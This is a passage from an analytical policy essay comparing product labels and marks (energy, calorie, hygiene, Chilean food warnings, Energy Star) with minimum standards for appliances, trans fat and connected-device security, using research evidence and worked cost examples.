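Running costs on energy labels probably become less effective in the same way. In 2013 and 2014 the Behavioural Insights Team, which also carried out the British study, ran a trial in 38 John Lewis department stores, some of which gave shoppers the lifetime running costs of laundry machines. The average annual electricity use of washer-dryers sold in those stores was 0.7% lower than in the other stores, and there was no significant difference for washing machines or tumble dryers. In the fridge-freezer experiment, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people choosing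 the efficient model would cut average consumption by 2.8%, assuming half chose it with the ordinary label. The running costs in the John Lewis trial were on a separate sheet, however, so shoppers may have missed them.

Calorie labels have the most evidence behind them. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane systematic review, pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. Labels reduced the energy people selected in a 600-kilocalorie meal by 11 kilocalories (plausible range 6 to 15), or 1.8%. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* compares this to about two almonds. Labels reduced what people ate by more, 35 kilocalories, but that estimate came from eight studies, mostly in laboratories, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty.

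A typical mark shifts stated choices by 5 to 15 percentage points and improves what people actually buy by 1 or 2%, if at all. These figures cover only the effect on people's choices and leave out others, such as the recipe changes that followed Chile's food warnings.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

One study seemed to show that a simple mark could improve public health. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998, and Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% afterwards compared with the rest of California. They concluded that the cards had led restaurants to improve their hygiene, and people cited the finding in policy debates for years as evidence that simple disclosure works.

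*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the original result did not hold up under better data and methods. The original study covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and added data from 1990 to 2015 on illnesses that doctors must report. They also pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California. Admissions there would have fallen as the outbreak faded, even without grade cards, so comparing the region with the whole state would have made the cards look responsible for the drop.

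Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was clear only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The title of Handan-Nader and Ho's (2019) response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, points to the weakness of this defence, which works only if counties without grade cards improved about as much as Los Angeles, and just as quickly. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, and the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence for grades.

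There is better evidence that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. These results do not show that fewer people became ill.

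### Who responds least

In the United States, low-income buyers respond least to energy labels. When Houde treats all buyers as alike, the poorest third seem to discount future electricity costs at 34% a year, as if they were extremely impatient. When he separates out people who ignore energy, the rate for the rest of that group falls to about 8%, so much of the difference seems to come from attention. Poorer buyers do respond to money. Houde estimates that 35% of them would take up a rebate on a certified model, compared with 10% of the richest third.

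The stated-choice studies show a different pattern. In the German experiment, people without a degree and people who did not know the price of electricity were each about 5 percentage points more likely to pay €30 for the better letter. The British experiment found no major differences by age, sex, ethnicity or region. One explanation is that less informed people rely heavily on a mark when shown it but are less likely to look for it in a shop. It is not yet known how the effect of calorie labels varies with socioeconomic status. Of the 25 studies that Clarke and colleagues reviewed, 18 involved people of high socioeconomic status, and only one focused on people of low status.

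### When a simple mark works better

The Yelp alert suggests that a simple mark is most useful to people who would otherwise use no information at all. The mark also has to help them compare products. In the French supermarkets, the Nutri-Score's single letter did better than two labels that listed energy, fat, sugars and salt separately. But SENS, another simple label, had no beneficial effect. It showed one coloured pyramid with advice on how often to eat the food, while the Nutri-Score showed the product's place on the full scale from A to E. Shopper surveys in the stores suggested that the Nutri-Score did well because it attracted attention and helped people rank products. Most of its effect came from fresh prepared foods, where nutritional quality varied most and switching could therefore do the most good.

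Detail is more useful when products are close to a class limit or when the right choice depends on the buyer. Someone with cheap electricity or a holiday cottage needs the running cost more than the class letter. A label can include both, and in the German experiment people made more efficient choices between the realistic pairs when the label showed both.

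## How manufacturers change products to earn or avoid a mark

A label that changes only 2% of purchases can still be worth a lot to a manufacturer. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 washing machines a year at a profit of €40 each, and its model narrowly misses a better energy class. If reaching that class would raise sales by 2%, the firm would earn another €80,000 a year. A redesign that adds 50 cents to the cost of each machine would take €51,000 of that, leaving a gain of €29,000. All 102,000 buyers would then get the more efficient machine, including the 100,000 who would have bought the old one.

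A firm has less reason to redesign a model that is far from the limit. If reaching the better class would cost €5 a machine, the firm leaves the design unchanged, and a partial improvement would earn it nothing.

### Finding the response in a histogram

Researchers look for this behaviour in bunching, the clustering of products just on the favourable side of a limit. Suppose 300 refrigerator models are on sale and a class ends at an index of 80, with lower figures being better:

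| Index | Models on sale | Models expected without the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 70 to 75 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 75 to 80 | 80 | 48 | +32 |
| 80 to 85 | 20 | 52 | −32 |
| 85 to 90 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 90 to 95 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The researcher estimates the expected numbers in the two rows next to the limit by fitting a line through the other four. Here 32 models seem to have crossed the limit. If each improved by 5 points, the average index of all 300 fell by about half a point, or 0.7%, so bunching that looks dramatic in a chart can save very little electricity.

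The method assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the limit, which is not always true. Chile now requires a warning on drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) points out that many milks were already clustered around that level before the law, because whole milk naturally contains about that much sugar. Bunching in the models on offer comes from makers, while bunching in sales also reflects buyers' choices. If makers declare the figures themselves, some models may have crossed the limit through favourable measurement.

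### Washing machines in Europe, refrigerators in America

Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, applied the method to washing machines and found that sales were strongly concentrated around the class limits. Both manufacturers and buyers contributed to this. The label pulled models over the nearest limit and also created a new market segment at the limit of the highest class. Kesselring found no price premium for better classes and argues that competition prevented one.

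*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examines the refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Most models clustered at either the legal minimum for energy efficiency or the requirement for the Energy Star badge. The Energy Star requirement was 10% better than the minimum until 2004, then 15%, and 20% from April 2008, and the cluster at that requirement moved with each change. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the scheme, usually announced a change a year ahead. Manufacturers brought out complying models within that year and dropped the others once the new requirement applied.

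Certified refrigerators also differed in features that had little to do with electricity use. Of the models that met the 2008 requirement, 25% had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9% of those that were never certified. Houde interprets this as a way of sorting customers, since people willing to pay for certification tend to have higher incomes and may also want a better-looking refrigerator.

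Sellers also charged more for models with the star. Houde estimates a premium of 1% to 6%, which matches the $16 to $75 that the average buyer would pay for the star. The much larger sums in the previous section apply only to the minority of buyers who rely on it. One estimate uses April 2008, when 1,193 models lost the star without any change to the appliances. Their prices did not drop, but the prices of other models rose. Relative to those models, the decertified ones became 3.4% cheaper by list price and 1.7% cheaper by the price buyers paid.

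This estimate is fragile. List prices of models that had never been certified were already rising before April. When Houde left those models out, the effect on the price paid ranged from 0.3% to 3% and was clearly different from zero in only one of four versions. Two other methods also gave small premiums. One used models that lost the star in 2010 over a faulty test, and the other used near-identical models that differed only in energy use.

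The type of appliance probably doesn't explain why Europe and America differ, because Houde found premiums of similar size for American clothes washers. Competition may be stronger in Europe, as Kesselring's argument implies. The design of the marks could also matter. Energy Star divides the market into two groups with a wide gap between them, which makes it easier to charge more on one side. On a scale with several classes, a maker that overcharges for one class faces close rivals in the next. Europe may also have a premium of 1% or 2% that is too small to detect.

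If sellers charge a premium for the more efficient machine, they take part of the savings that buyers would otherwise keep, and some buyers choose the less efficient model because it is cheaper.

### Chile's food warnings

Chile's law produced a response across a whole food supply. Since June 2016, packaged foods have had to carry a warning on the front for each limit they exceed, and the limits became stricter in two further stages:

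| Per 100 g or 100 ml | Solids: 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | Liquids: 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kcal) | 350 | 300 | 275 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Sugar (g) | 22.5 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Saturated fat (g) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sodium (mg) | 800 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Foods without added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup are exempt, so plain oats carry no warning despite their calories. The law also bans selling labelled foods in schools and advertising them to children under 14. A maker could therefore profit from avoiding a warning even if no shopper ever read one, and studies of the law measure the combined effect of the warnings and the bans.

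Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, tracked purchases of 94 breakfast cereals by 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile between 2015 and 2018. Sales of cereals with a warning label fell by 26% relative to those without one. Part of that gap came from higher sales of unlabelled cereals, so sales of labelled ones fell by less than 26%. The relative fall was about 40% and lasted for labelled cereals that buyers had thought were low in calories, but it faded within six months for those they already knew were high in calories.

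Cereal makers changed their recipes. Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, eight of them right at 350 kilocalories. Of 27 above the sugar limit, nine got below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. With market shares held at their old levels, the average cereal had 11.5% less sugar and 2.8% fewer calories.

To separate the two channels, Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market and ran it with some responses switched off. If buyers alone reacted, sugar intake from cereal fell by 6.8% and calories by 0.6%. This cannot be added to the 11.5%, because each figure comes from counting its own channel first. The model also values the policy for buyers, taking account of taste, price and health:

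| Who responds in the model | Gain per customer per year |
|---|---|
| Buyers only | $0.27 |
| Buyers, and makers through prices | $0.25 |
| Buyers, and makers through prices and recipes | $0.46 |

Recipe changes made the policy about 70% more valuable than it would have been if only buyers had reacted, even though they raised the production cost of the changed cereals by an amount equal to 4.4% of the average price. Reformulation lets buyers keep a cereal they like, which many would otherwise give up for something plainer, such as oatmeal. This benefit follows from the model's assumption that makers hold taste constant, which product managers at the two largest cereal companies confirmed was their aim.

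Barahona and colleagues found in 2025 that sugar per dollar spent on all food fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell by 6%. Part of the fall remains when they hold every product at its 2016 recipe. That part comes from shoppers choosing different products, and the rest comes from reformulation. Because the law covered the whole country at once, they had no unaffected shoppers for comparison. The main reason to credit the law is that the drop was sharp when the warnings appeared.

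### What replaced the sugar

Cereal makers mostly turned to sweeteners. Barahona and colleagues checked the ingredients of 17 reformulated cereals and found that 47% had started using maltitol, 35% stevia and 29% sucralose. In *Did the sweetness of beverages change*, Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022) report a similar shift in drinks. They note that these sweeteners taste sweeter than sugar and could affect what people come to like.

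*Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* reports that 815 of 1,489 foods and drinks on sale in Santiago contained at least one such sweetener, including 98% of flavoured milks and 99% of juice powders. That is a higher share than in Brazil, Mexico, Spain or the United States. The study counted products only once, so it doesn't show how much of the sweetener use began with the law.

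Whether the swap is a loss depends on how sweeteners affect health over many years. The model of the cereal market treats every replacement ingredient as harmless, so the $0.46 figure is too high if any of them is harmful.

### Where the incentive runs out

A threshold rewards a manufacturer only for crossing it. A cereal that drops from 23 to 22 grams of sugar avoids the 2016 warning, while one that drops from 45 to 30 grams keeps it. A tax on each gram would reward both reductions, and the second far more. In the cereal model, the best sugar tax cut sugar intake 31% more than warnings did, but buyers were better off with well-set warnings because the tax cost them money.

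Products that only just meet the limits also make the mark less informative. Interviews in Chile suggested that shoppers did not realise makers were keeping products just below the limits. In the model, all the health gain from recipe changes came from calories. Buyers were no better off on sugar, because the unlabelled group now included cereals with sugar just below the limit.

Manufacturers can also make a product worse in other respects. Barahona and colleagues conclude that this was rare in Chile and that a recipe change usually improved several nutrients together. But in their figures, solid foods that got under the sugar limit lost 11.7 grams of sugar per 100 grams on average and gained 206 milligrams of sodium. That increase is about a quarter of the 2016 sodium limit, so a food could gain that much sodium without getting a new warning.

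Manufacturers also gain little by exceeding the requirement for a mark. American makers offered few refrigerators that clearly beat the Energy Star requirement, except when a stricter one was on the way. Houde suggests that buyers who look only for the star leave little demand for anything better, and that makers may also hold back improvements to keep regulators from tightening the requirement. Class A on the EU energy label has the same weakness, since there is no higher class.

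### When makers respond most

Chilean yogurt makers got nearly all of their products that exceeded the sugar limit under it, while cookie makers did so for fewer than 10% of theirs. Barahona and colleagues attribute the difference largely to cost. Cheap sweeteners can replace sugar in yogurt and juice, but sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it. The starting sugar level also mattered, as categories whose products were already close to the limit changed more.

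A maker also has to expect a warning to reduce sales before it will change a product. Warnings cut relative sales of labelled soft drinks by only about 10%, because people already knew which ones were sugary. The correlation between people's beliefs and the true figures was 0.94 for sugar in soft drinks, compared with 0.23 for calories in cereal.

Manufacturers probably change their products more under mandatory labelling schemes than under voluntary ones. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, concludes this because a voluntary scheme lets them label only the products that are already healthy or easy to fix. However, it found just eight studies of a mandatory scheme, from three countries, and none that allowed a direct comparison of mandatory and voluntary schemes. The pooled evidence on trans fat is also inconsistent. A 2019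 meta-analysis by Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, announced in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), found a significant fall in trans fat after labelling, but the systematic review found that fall only with endorsement marks.

Regulators can strengthen the incentive to change recipes through their choice of limit. In a version of the cereal model that covers sugar alone, the most informative limit is 16.5 grams per 100 grams. If manufacturers can change their recipes, the best limit drops to 8.5 grams, which cuts sugar intake by a further 38%. Chile's 2019 limit of 10 grams is close to that. By 2021, many drinks and yogurts had moved to just under the stricter limits, but other solid foods had changed much less.

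A single limit for all solid foods cannot suit both yogurt and cookies. In the Walmart data, 59% of food spending went to categories where nearly every product or almost none carried a warning, so the warnings gave shoppers little help in choosing between similar products within those categories. Chile's legislators considered separate limits for each category but rejected them, partly because a cookie without a warning might then look as healthy as a yogurt without one.

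## Marks compared with minimum standards: refrigerators, trans fat and connected devices

Few studies compare a mark with a minimum standard on the same products. The most direct comparison is by Doganoglu and colleagues, who modelled the European refrigerator market with sales data from four countries to predict what each tool would have done alone. The sales data by themselves cannot separate the two effects, because the EU introduced a stricter minimum standard and the new A to G label on the same day, 1 March 2021. By December 2022, the refrigerators people bought used 3.3% to 4.2% less electricity than those bought in March 2021, after adjusting for size and features, but some of that fall may have come from the standard or from neither tool.

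### Relabelling, taxing and banning refrigerators

In the model, each shopper picks the refrigerator with the highest value to them, or buys none:

value = features − α × (price + γ × lifetime electricity cost) + personal taste

Here α is how strongly price deters shoppers, and γ is the weight they give to future electricity bills. A shopper with a γ of 1 treats a euro of electricity like a euro on the price tag, and one with a γ of 0 ignores electricity costs. In the model, shoppers know only the average consumption of each energy class, keep the appliance for 15 years and expect electricity prices to stay the same. Each manufacturer sets the prices that maximise its profit, given its rivals' prices.

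With the new label, the estimate of γ rose from 0.34 to 0.47 in Belgium, from 0.38 to 0.42 in France and from 0.55 to 0.60 in Germany, but fell from 0.82 to 0.79 in Poland. In Belgium, electricity for an average class F model costs about €140 more over 15 years than for an average class E model. A shopper would count that as €48 with the old weight and €66 with the new one. The €18 increase is small compared with the price of refrigerators in these classes, which is €600 or more.

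The researchers then simulated three policies. For the relabelling, they gave the models on sale in February 2021 their new letters and left the appliances unchanged. For the ban, they replaced every class F or G model with an otherwise identical class E model that used less electricity and cost more to make. The third policy taxed models with above-average electricity costs and gave rebates on the rest, with the taxes roughly covering the rebates. One version corrected only for buyers' neglect of running costs, which in France meant a tax of 58 cents for every euro of lifetime electricity cost above the average. The other added 15 cents for the damage from carbon emissions.

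| Change in average electricity use | Belgium | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | −1.8% | −0.7% | −2.2% | −1.9% |
| Taxes and rebates, for buyers' neglect | −4.7% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −1.8% |
| Taxes and rebates, for neglect and carbon | −6.0% | −4.5% | −6.0% | −3.2% |
| Ban on classes F and G | −12.7% | −15.5% | −9.6% | −13.5% |
| *Price rise under the ban* | 8.7% | 9.4% | 6.4% | 8.4% |

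The ban has a large effect because classes F and G were so popular. In March 2021 they made up 74% of sales in France, where the ban saves the most, and 42% in Germany, where it saves the least. The new label leads only some of these buyers to choose a more efficient class. In Belgium it cuts class F's share from 53% to 45%.

### How far to trust the comparison

The label simulation covers only the choice channel and leaves out any response from makers, while the simulated ban works almost entirely through the product channel. The previous section gave reasons to think that makers do respond to labels, so the true gap between the label and the ban is probably smaller than the table shows.

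The gap between the label's savings and the ban's is unlikely to close everywhere. To match the ban, makers' response to the label would have to save another 7.4% in Germany, more than three times what shoppers' switching saves, and another 14.8% in France, about 20 times as much as switching saves there. In Chile, where makers responded strongly, new recipes cut the sugar in cereal by less than twice as much as shoppers' switching did.

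The choice of demand model matters more for the label than for the ban. In a second version of the model, shoppers value each letter directly instead of the electricity cost behind it. The label then cuts consumption by 2.7% in France, 3.1% in Belgium, 6.4% in Germany and 8.8% in Poland, while the ban's effect barely changes. Polish makers would then need to add only 4.5% for the label to match the ban. The ban still cuts consumption more in all four countries, but anyone who quotes the 0.7% to 2.2% range for the label should mention that a reasonable alternative gives 2.7% to 8.8%.

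The simulated ban is also easier on shoppers than a real one would be. It replaces every banned model with an otherwise identical class E model, so no shopper loses a size or a style. In practice, some makers would drop a model instead of redesigning it. The French results are also limited because the researchers had to leave out retailers' own brands, which account for a large share of sales in France.

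Most buyers would recover the higher price of a class E refrigerator through lower electricity costs. In Belgium the average class F model cost €600 and the average class E model €675, but with 15 years of electricity the totals were €1,589 for class F and €1,524 for class E. Class E was also €63 cheaper overall in France and €30 cheaper in Germany, but €15 more expensive in Poland. These are rough comparisons, since the models in each class differ in size and features. The lower total may not matter to a household that cannot afford the extra €75 when its old refrigerator fails.

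Doganoglu and colleagues cite a study of eight European countries by Guetlein and others, in which removing inefficient refrigerators did the most harm to people who knew little about energy, though not necessarily to people on low incomes. They also cite a study of American refrigerators by Houde and Myers, which found that a minimum standard left people better off than a tax with the same environmental effect. A tax raises the price of inefficient models even for people who had already worked out the running cost, whereas a standard changes only the choices of people who would have bought the models it removes.

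The EU's own cap has excluded new models in classes F and G since March 2024, so later sales data could test the prediction.

### What bans did to appliances

*Banning Products with Low Energy Efficiency* (Buettner and Kesselring, 2024) used unit sales of individual models to study an earlier ban, which removed household appliances below a minimum standard from the EU market in 2014. The ban moved the market substantially towards efficient products. Although regulators often worry about setting standards too high, the study concluded that the EU had set this one too low, and that banning a larger part of the market would have saved more energy at a lower adjustment cost.

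The best-known complaint about standards concerns American clothes washers. A rule issued in the last days of the Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency for new washers. Starting in 2004, they had to be 22% more efficient than the existing minimum, and starting in 2007, 35% more efficient. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of regulation, objected in *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* that the rule would drive out the top-loading machines that most Americans preferred. The government had assumed that households washed 392 loads a year, or about seven and a half a week, but the centre calculated that those washing fewer than six a week would lose money. It argued that if buyers were misinformed about running costs, the government should inform them.

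Some of the feared effects occurred. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Spinning Out of Control*, the rule greatly increased the market share of front-loading machines, and owners later brought successful class actions over faults in the new washers. In *The Hidden Cost of Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards*, Houde and Wekhof (2026) studied the market from 2001 to 2011 and found that quality apart from energy efficiency fell or did not improve after the main change in the standard. Overall quality still rose over the decade because the gains in efficiency quickly outweighed the losses.

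Lower bills can outweigh a loss of quality without restoring it, so the losses may have lasted longer than the average implies for some households that cared about a short wash or a quiet machine. *Measuring Energy Efficiency*, which covers the same years, also found that quality problems in washers and refrigerators made the savings smaller than the Department of Energy had forecast. If the efficiency gains were smaller in people's homes than in the ratings, they made up for less of the lost quality.

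Brucal and Roberts (2015), in *Can Energy Efficiency Standards Reduce Prices and Improve Quality?*, followed the prices of the same washer models over time and found that, contrary to critics' predictions, prices fell for a given quality, while quality rose. There was no similar market without a standard for comparison, so it is hard to know whether prices would otherwise have fallen faster.

The Mercatus Center's argument for informing buyers also depends on their using the information, and many of the refrigerator buyers in Houde's data seemed to ignore energy use despite a compulsory label. The American energy law of 1975 provided for this by making the label the first resort and calling for a standard where labelling was "not likely to be sufficient".

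A standard also helps only the people who use the products it covers. Brocklehurst (2025), in *Weighed in the balance*, notes that the United States has had efficiency standards for household tumble dryers since 1988 but none for the commercial machines in laundrettes. People without their own dryer therefore get no protection from the rule.

### Trans fat before and after the bans

Regulators have used both tools on trans fat for longer. Most trans fat comes from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil, which food makers used because it was cheap, kept well and improved texture. It raises harmful cholesterol and lowers protective cholesterol, and evidence that it causes heart disease has built up since the 1990s. The United States has required packaged foods to list trans fat on the nutrition panel since 2006, and its Food and Drug Administration later withdrew approval for partially hydrogenated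 oils. Denmark set a legal limit earlier, in 2003.

*Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* (Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues, 2017) covers 23 studies of policies and programmes to reduce trans fat. Some of its results appear below, along with Dutch figures from a scoping review, *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*.

| Place and years | Policy | Before | After |
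|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1976 to 1995 | Several measures, before the legal limit | 4.5 g a day | 1.5 g a day |
| Denmark, after the limit | Legal limit | 1.5 g a day (1995) | Almost none |
| Canada, 2004 to 2008 | Voluntary limits | 4.9 g a day | 3.4 g a day |
| Netherlands | Voluntary reformulation | 1.0% of energy | 0.8% of energy |
| New York restaurants, 2007 to 2009 | Legal restriction | 2.91 g per purchase | 0.51 g per purchase |

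In Denmark, two thirds of the fall in trans fat came before the law. The legal limit completed the reduction, which voluntary action did not do elsewhere. Canadians were still eating 3.4 grams a day after four years, above the World Health Organization's target of 2 grams. The Canadian figures have no comparison group, so other changes in those years may account for part of the decline.

The New York study is a good test of a ban because it compared what people bought before and after the city restricted trans fat. Researchers collected receipts from nearly 15,000 lunchtime purchases at 168 fast-food restaurants and found that the average amount of trans fat fell by 82%. The rule also covered food that packet nutrition panels cannot, such as restaurant fries.

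Hyseni and colleagues estimate that labelling cuts trans fat intake by about 0.8 grams a day and mandatory reformulation by about 2.4 grams. The second figure needs care because it matches the New York result, which was a fall of 2.4 grams per purchase, not per day. The ranking is more reliable than the ratio, because a modelling study of England gave the same order. In *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a full ban halved the trans fat in the English diet, leaving only what occurs naturally in meat and dairy. Better labelling, together with the voluntary recipe changes it prompted, did at most half as well. If better-off shoppers paid more attention to labels, the poorest fifth of areas got an even smaller share of the benefit.

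Neither tool determines what replaces the trans fat. Hyseni and colleagues report a meta-analysis that estimated the effect of replacing a common type of partially hydrogenated oil, containing 20% trans fat, with other fats. Based on controlled trials, it estimated that the risk of heart disease would fall by about 9% to 10% with soybean, canola or sunflower oil, but by less than 3% with butter. Based on long-term studies of people's diets, it estimated almost no change with butter. A ban that pushed bakers towards butter would therefore lose much of its potential benefit, just as Chile's warnings may have lost some of theirs to sweeteners.

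### Did the label prepare the ground for the ban?

In the United States, trans fat labelling came before the end of approval, which suggests that the label made a ban easier. A plausible mechanism is that a label showing trans fat gives manufacturers a reason to find another oil. Once enough have switched, regulators know that a replacement exists and roughly what it costs, and fewer firms have a reason to fight a ban. The pooled evidence that trans fat in food fell after labelling, though inconsistent, fits this account, as does the American rollover case, where disclosure preceded a standard.

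The trans fat label may not have led to the ban, because medical evidence against trans fat was growing throughout and could have produced both. Denmark also reached a ban after a long decline that Hyseni and colleagues attribute to several measures together, so a label cannot have been essential. They stress that the Danish success took a decade of sustained political will.

A label can also delay a ban by serving as a political substitute for it. In the English model, each year with a label instead of a ban loses at least half of the possible reduction. Labels probably made the American ban easier, but that is a weak reason for other countries to start with a label, since they can now see that the replacement oils work.

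### Two paths for connected devices

Harm to strangers matters more with connected devices, such as home cameras, baby monitors and smart plugs, because attackers can take over thousands of them and use them together to attack a website or a hospital. Governments have responded in different ways.

The British government consulted on a compulsory security label and then legislated baseline requirements instead. Since April 2024, makers of consumer devices may not ship them with a shared default password. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and state how long the device will receive security updates. Only the password rule changes the product. The reporting rule is procedural, and the update rule sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one.

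Singapore launched a labelling scheme for connected devices in 2020. The scheme has four levels and is voluntary for most devices, but Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the first level, which therefore works as a minimum standard for them.

The United States has chosen a voluntary endorsement mark, the Cyber Trust Mark, which is still not available to shoppers more than three years after its announcement in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission rule that set up the scheme, *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), provides for a logo and a QR code that links to a public registry with more detail. Outside bodies called label administrators are to run the scheme, with a lead administrator to develop the standards and tests.

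That structure has been fragile. Neenan (2026) reported for Broadband Breakfast that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over the ties of its lead administrator, UL Solutions, to China. UL Solutions stepped down that December. Another administrator had already left in August, according to the FCC, which chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead in April 2026.

The FCC's latest proposals, published on 23 November 2026, are open for comment until 23 December. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027. The mark's meaning will depend on which security features a product needs and how laboratories test for them, and the note reports that the agency has yet to settle either.

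A security mark can go out of date sooner than an energy label. A refrigerator's consumption changes little after it leaves the factory, but a secure camera can become insecure as soon as someone finds a flaw in its software. According to Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a committee of stakeholders recommended that makers renew their certification every five years, while the FCC's security bureau prefers three. The agency is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and children's products. Even with a three-year renewal, a shopper could buy a marked camera that no laboratory had examined for almost three years.

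Makers have little reason to join quickly. Wiley notes that the FCC declined to shield participants from lawsuits or to override state law, so a company that displays the mark makes a public statement about its device's security that a plaintiff could use against it. But if the FCC did shield participants, the mark could excuse an unsafe product. A maker will join only if it expects the mark to sell enough extra devices to cover the costs of testing and legal risk, and the evidence suggests that few shoppers change their purchases because of a mark.

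Britain's rule, by contrast, already applies to every maker that sells there, but it requires much less than a full security test. Australia is also preparing a label. iTnews' *Minister to launch smart device security labelling pilot at Connecting Technology Summit* describes a pilot that lets vendors try the label before its general release.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when a mark or a minimum standard works better. A thousand people are each buying a camera. The insecure model is €10 cheaper than the secure one. Over its life, the insecure model causes expected harm of €15 to its owner, for example through stolen footage, and €10 to strangers. Without a policy, everybody buys the insecure model.

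Each insecure camera saves its buyer €10 and does €25 of harm, a net loss of €15. Suppose 30% of 1,000 buyers heed a security mark. They switch to the secure model because the €15 of harm to themselves exceeds the €10 they would save. The mark then prevents a net loss of 300 × €15 = €4,500. A standard that bans the insecure model makes all 1,000 buyers switch and prevents a net loss of 1,000 × €15 = €15,000.

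Now suppose that only 200 of the buyers face any risk, and the other 800 use the camera in a way that harms nobody, such as on a home network with no internet connection. The standard still gains €15 for each of the 200, or €3,000, but it makes the other 800 pay €10 each for protection they don't need. That costs €8,000, for an overall loss of €5,000. The mark gains 60 × €15 = €900, if the 800 know that they can ignore it.

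That last condition is optimistic, since most people in the German refrigerator experiment would pay for a better letter on the energy label even when it saved them almost nothing. If 30% of the 800 also buy the marked camera, together they waste €2,400 and the mark produces a net loss of €1,500. A mark therefore suits buyers with different needs only if they can tell whether it applies to them.

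The standard breaks even when 400 of the thousand buyers are exposed, and it does better than the mark once 488 are. Between those two numbers, it is better than doing nothing but worse than the mark.

How the harm is split matters as much as its size. Suppose the owner bears €5 of the €25 and strangers bear €20. Even a buyer who reads, understands and believes the mark will choose the insecure camera, because avoiding €5 of harm is not worth €10. The mark is then worth nothing unless some buyers pay to protect strangers. The standard is still worth €15,000 if all thousand buyers are exposed.

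These sums leave out the product channel. If losing 300 customers persuades the maker of the insecure camera to fix it, the remaining 700 buyers also get a secure one, and the mark achieves the same €15,000 as the standard. A voluntary mark is less likely to have this effect than a compulsory one, because shoppers cannot tell whether an unmarked camera failed the test or never took it.

### Choosing one tool, or using both

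In the example, a standard works better when most buyers face the risk. Trans fat meets this condition, since it affects nearly everyone's arteries, and food loses little when it is replaced. The case for refrigerators is slightly weaker, though they run all day in almost every home, so their buyers' needs vary less than those of washer owners, who may do three loads a week or ten. The washer dispute lasted so long partly because light users could reasonably object to the rule.

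The case for a minimum standard is also stronger when a product harms people other than its buyer, and connected devices do this more than the other two products. It is therefore odd that the United States has relied on a voluntary mark for connected devices while applying minimum standards to refrigerators. One defence is that a refrigerator standard can simply limit kilowatt-hours, while officials writing a security rule have to anticipate attacks that nobody has thought of yet. With a mark, they can revise their criteria without taking products off the shelves. But a mark also requires a test of whether a device is secure, so the same difficulty undermines it.

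A mark works better than a minimum standard when buyers have different needs, know them and bear most of the harm themselves. It also suits qualities that people disagree about. Some people would accept a louder washing machine for a lower price, and a label showing the noise in decibels lets each buyer choose, whereas a ban on loud machines would remove that option.

Regulators can also split a problem between the two tools, with a low standard for the part that nearly everybody should have and a mark for the rest. In the camera example, suppose that €2 of the €10 price gap pays for a unique password, which prevents €15 of the €25 harm, €6 of it to the owner and €9 to strangers. The other €8 pays for longer security updates, which prevent the remaining harm, €9 to the owner and €1 to strangers. A standard requires the password, and a mark covers the updates. With 30% of exposed buyers heeding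 the mark and the others ignoring it, the totals are as follows:

| Policy | All 1,000 buyers exposed | Only 200 exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mark alone | €4,500 | €900 |
| Standard for everything | €15,000 | −€5,000 |
| Standard for the password, mark for the updates | €13,600 | €1,120 |

The combination does nearly as well as the full standard when everyone is exposed, and it avoids the standard's large loss when few are. A regulator who doesn't know how many buyers are at risk would have good reason to prefer it. This result assumes that the cheap fix prevents most of the harm, which security specialists would have to establish for real devices.

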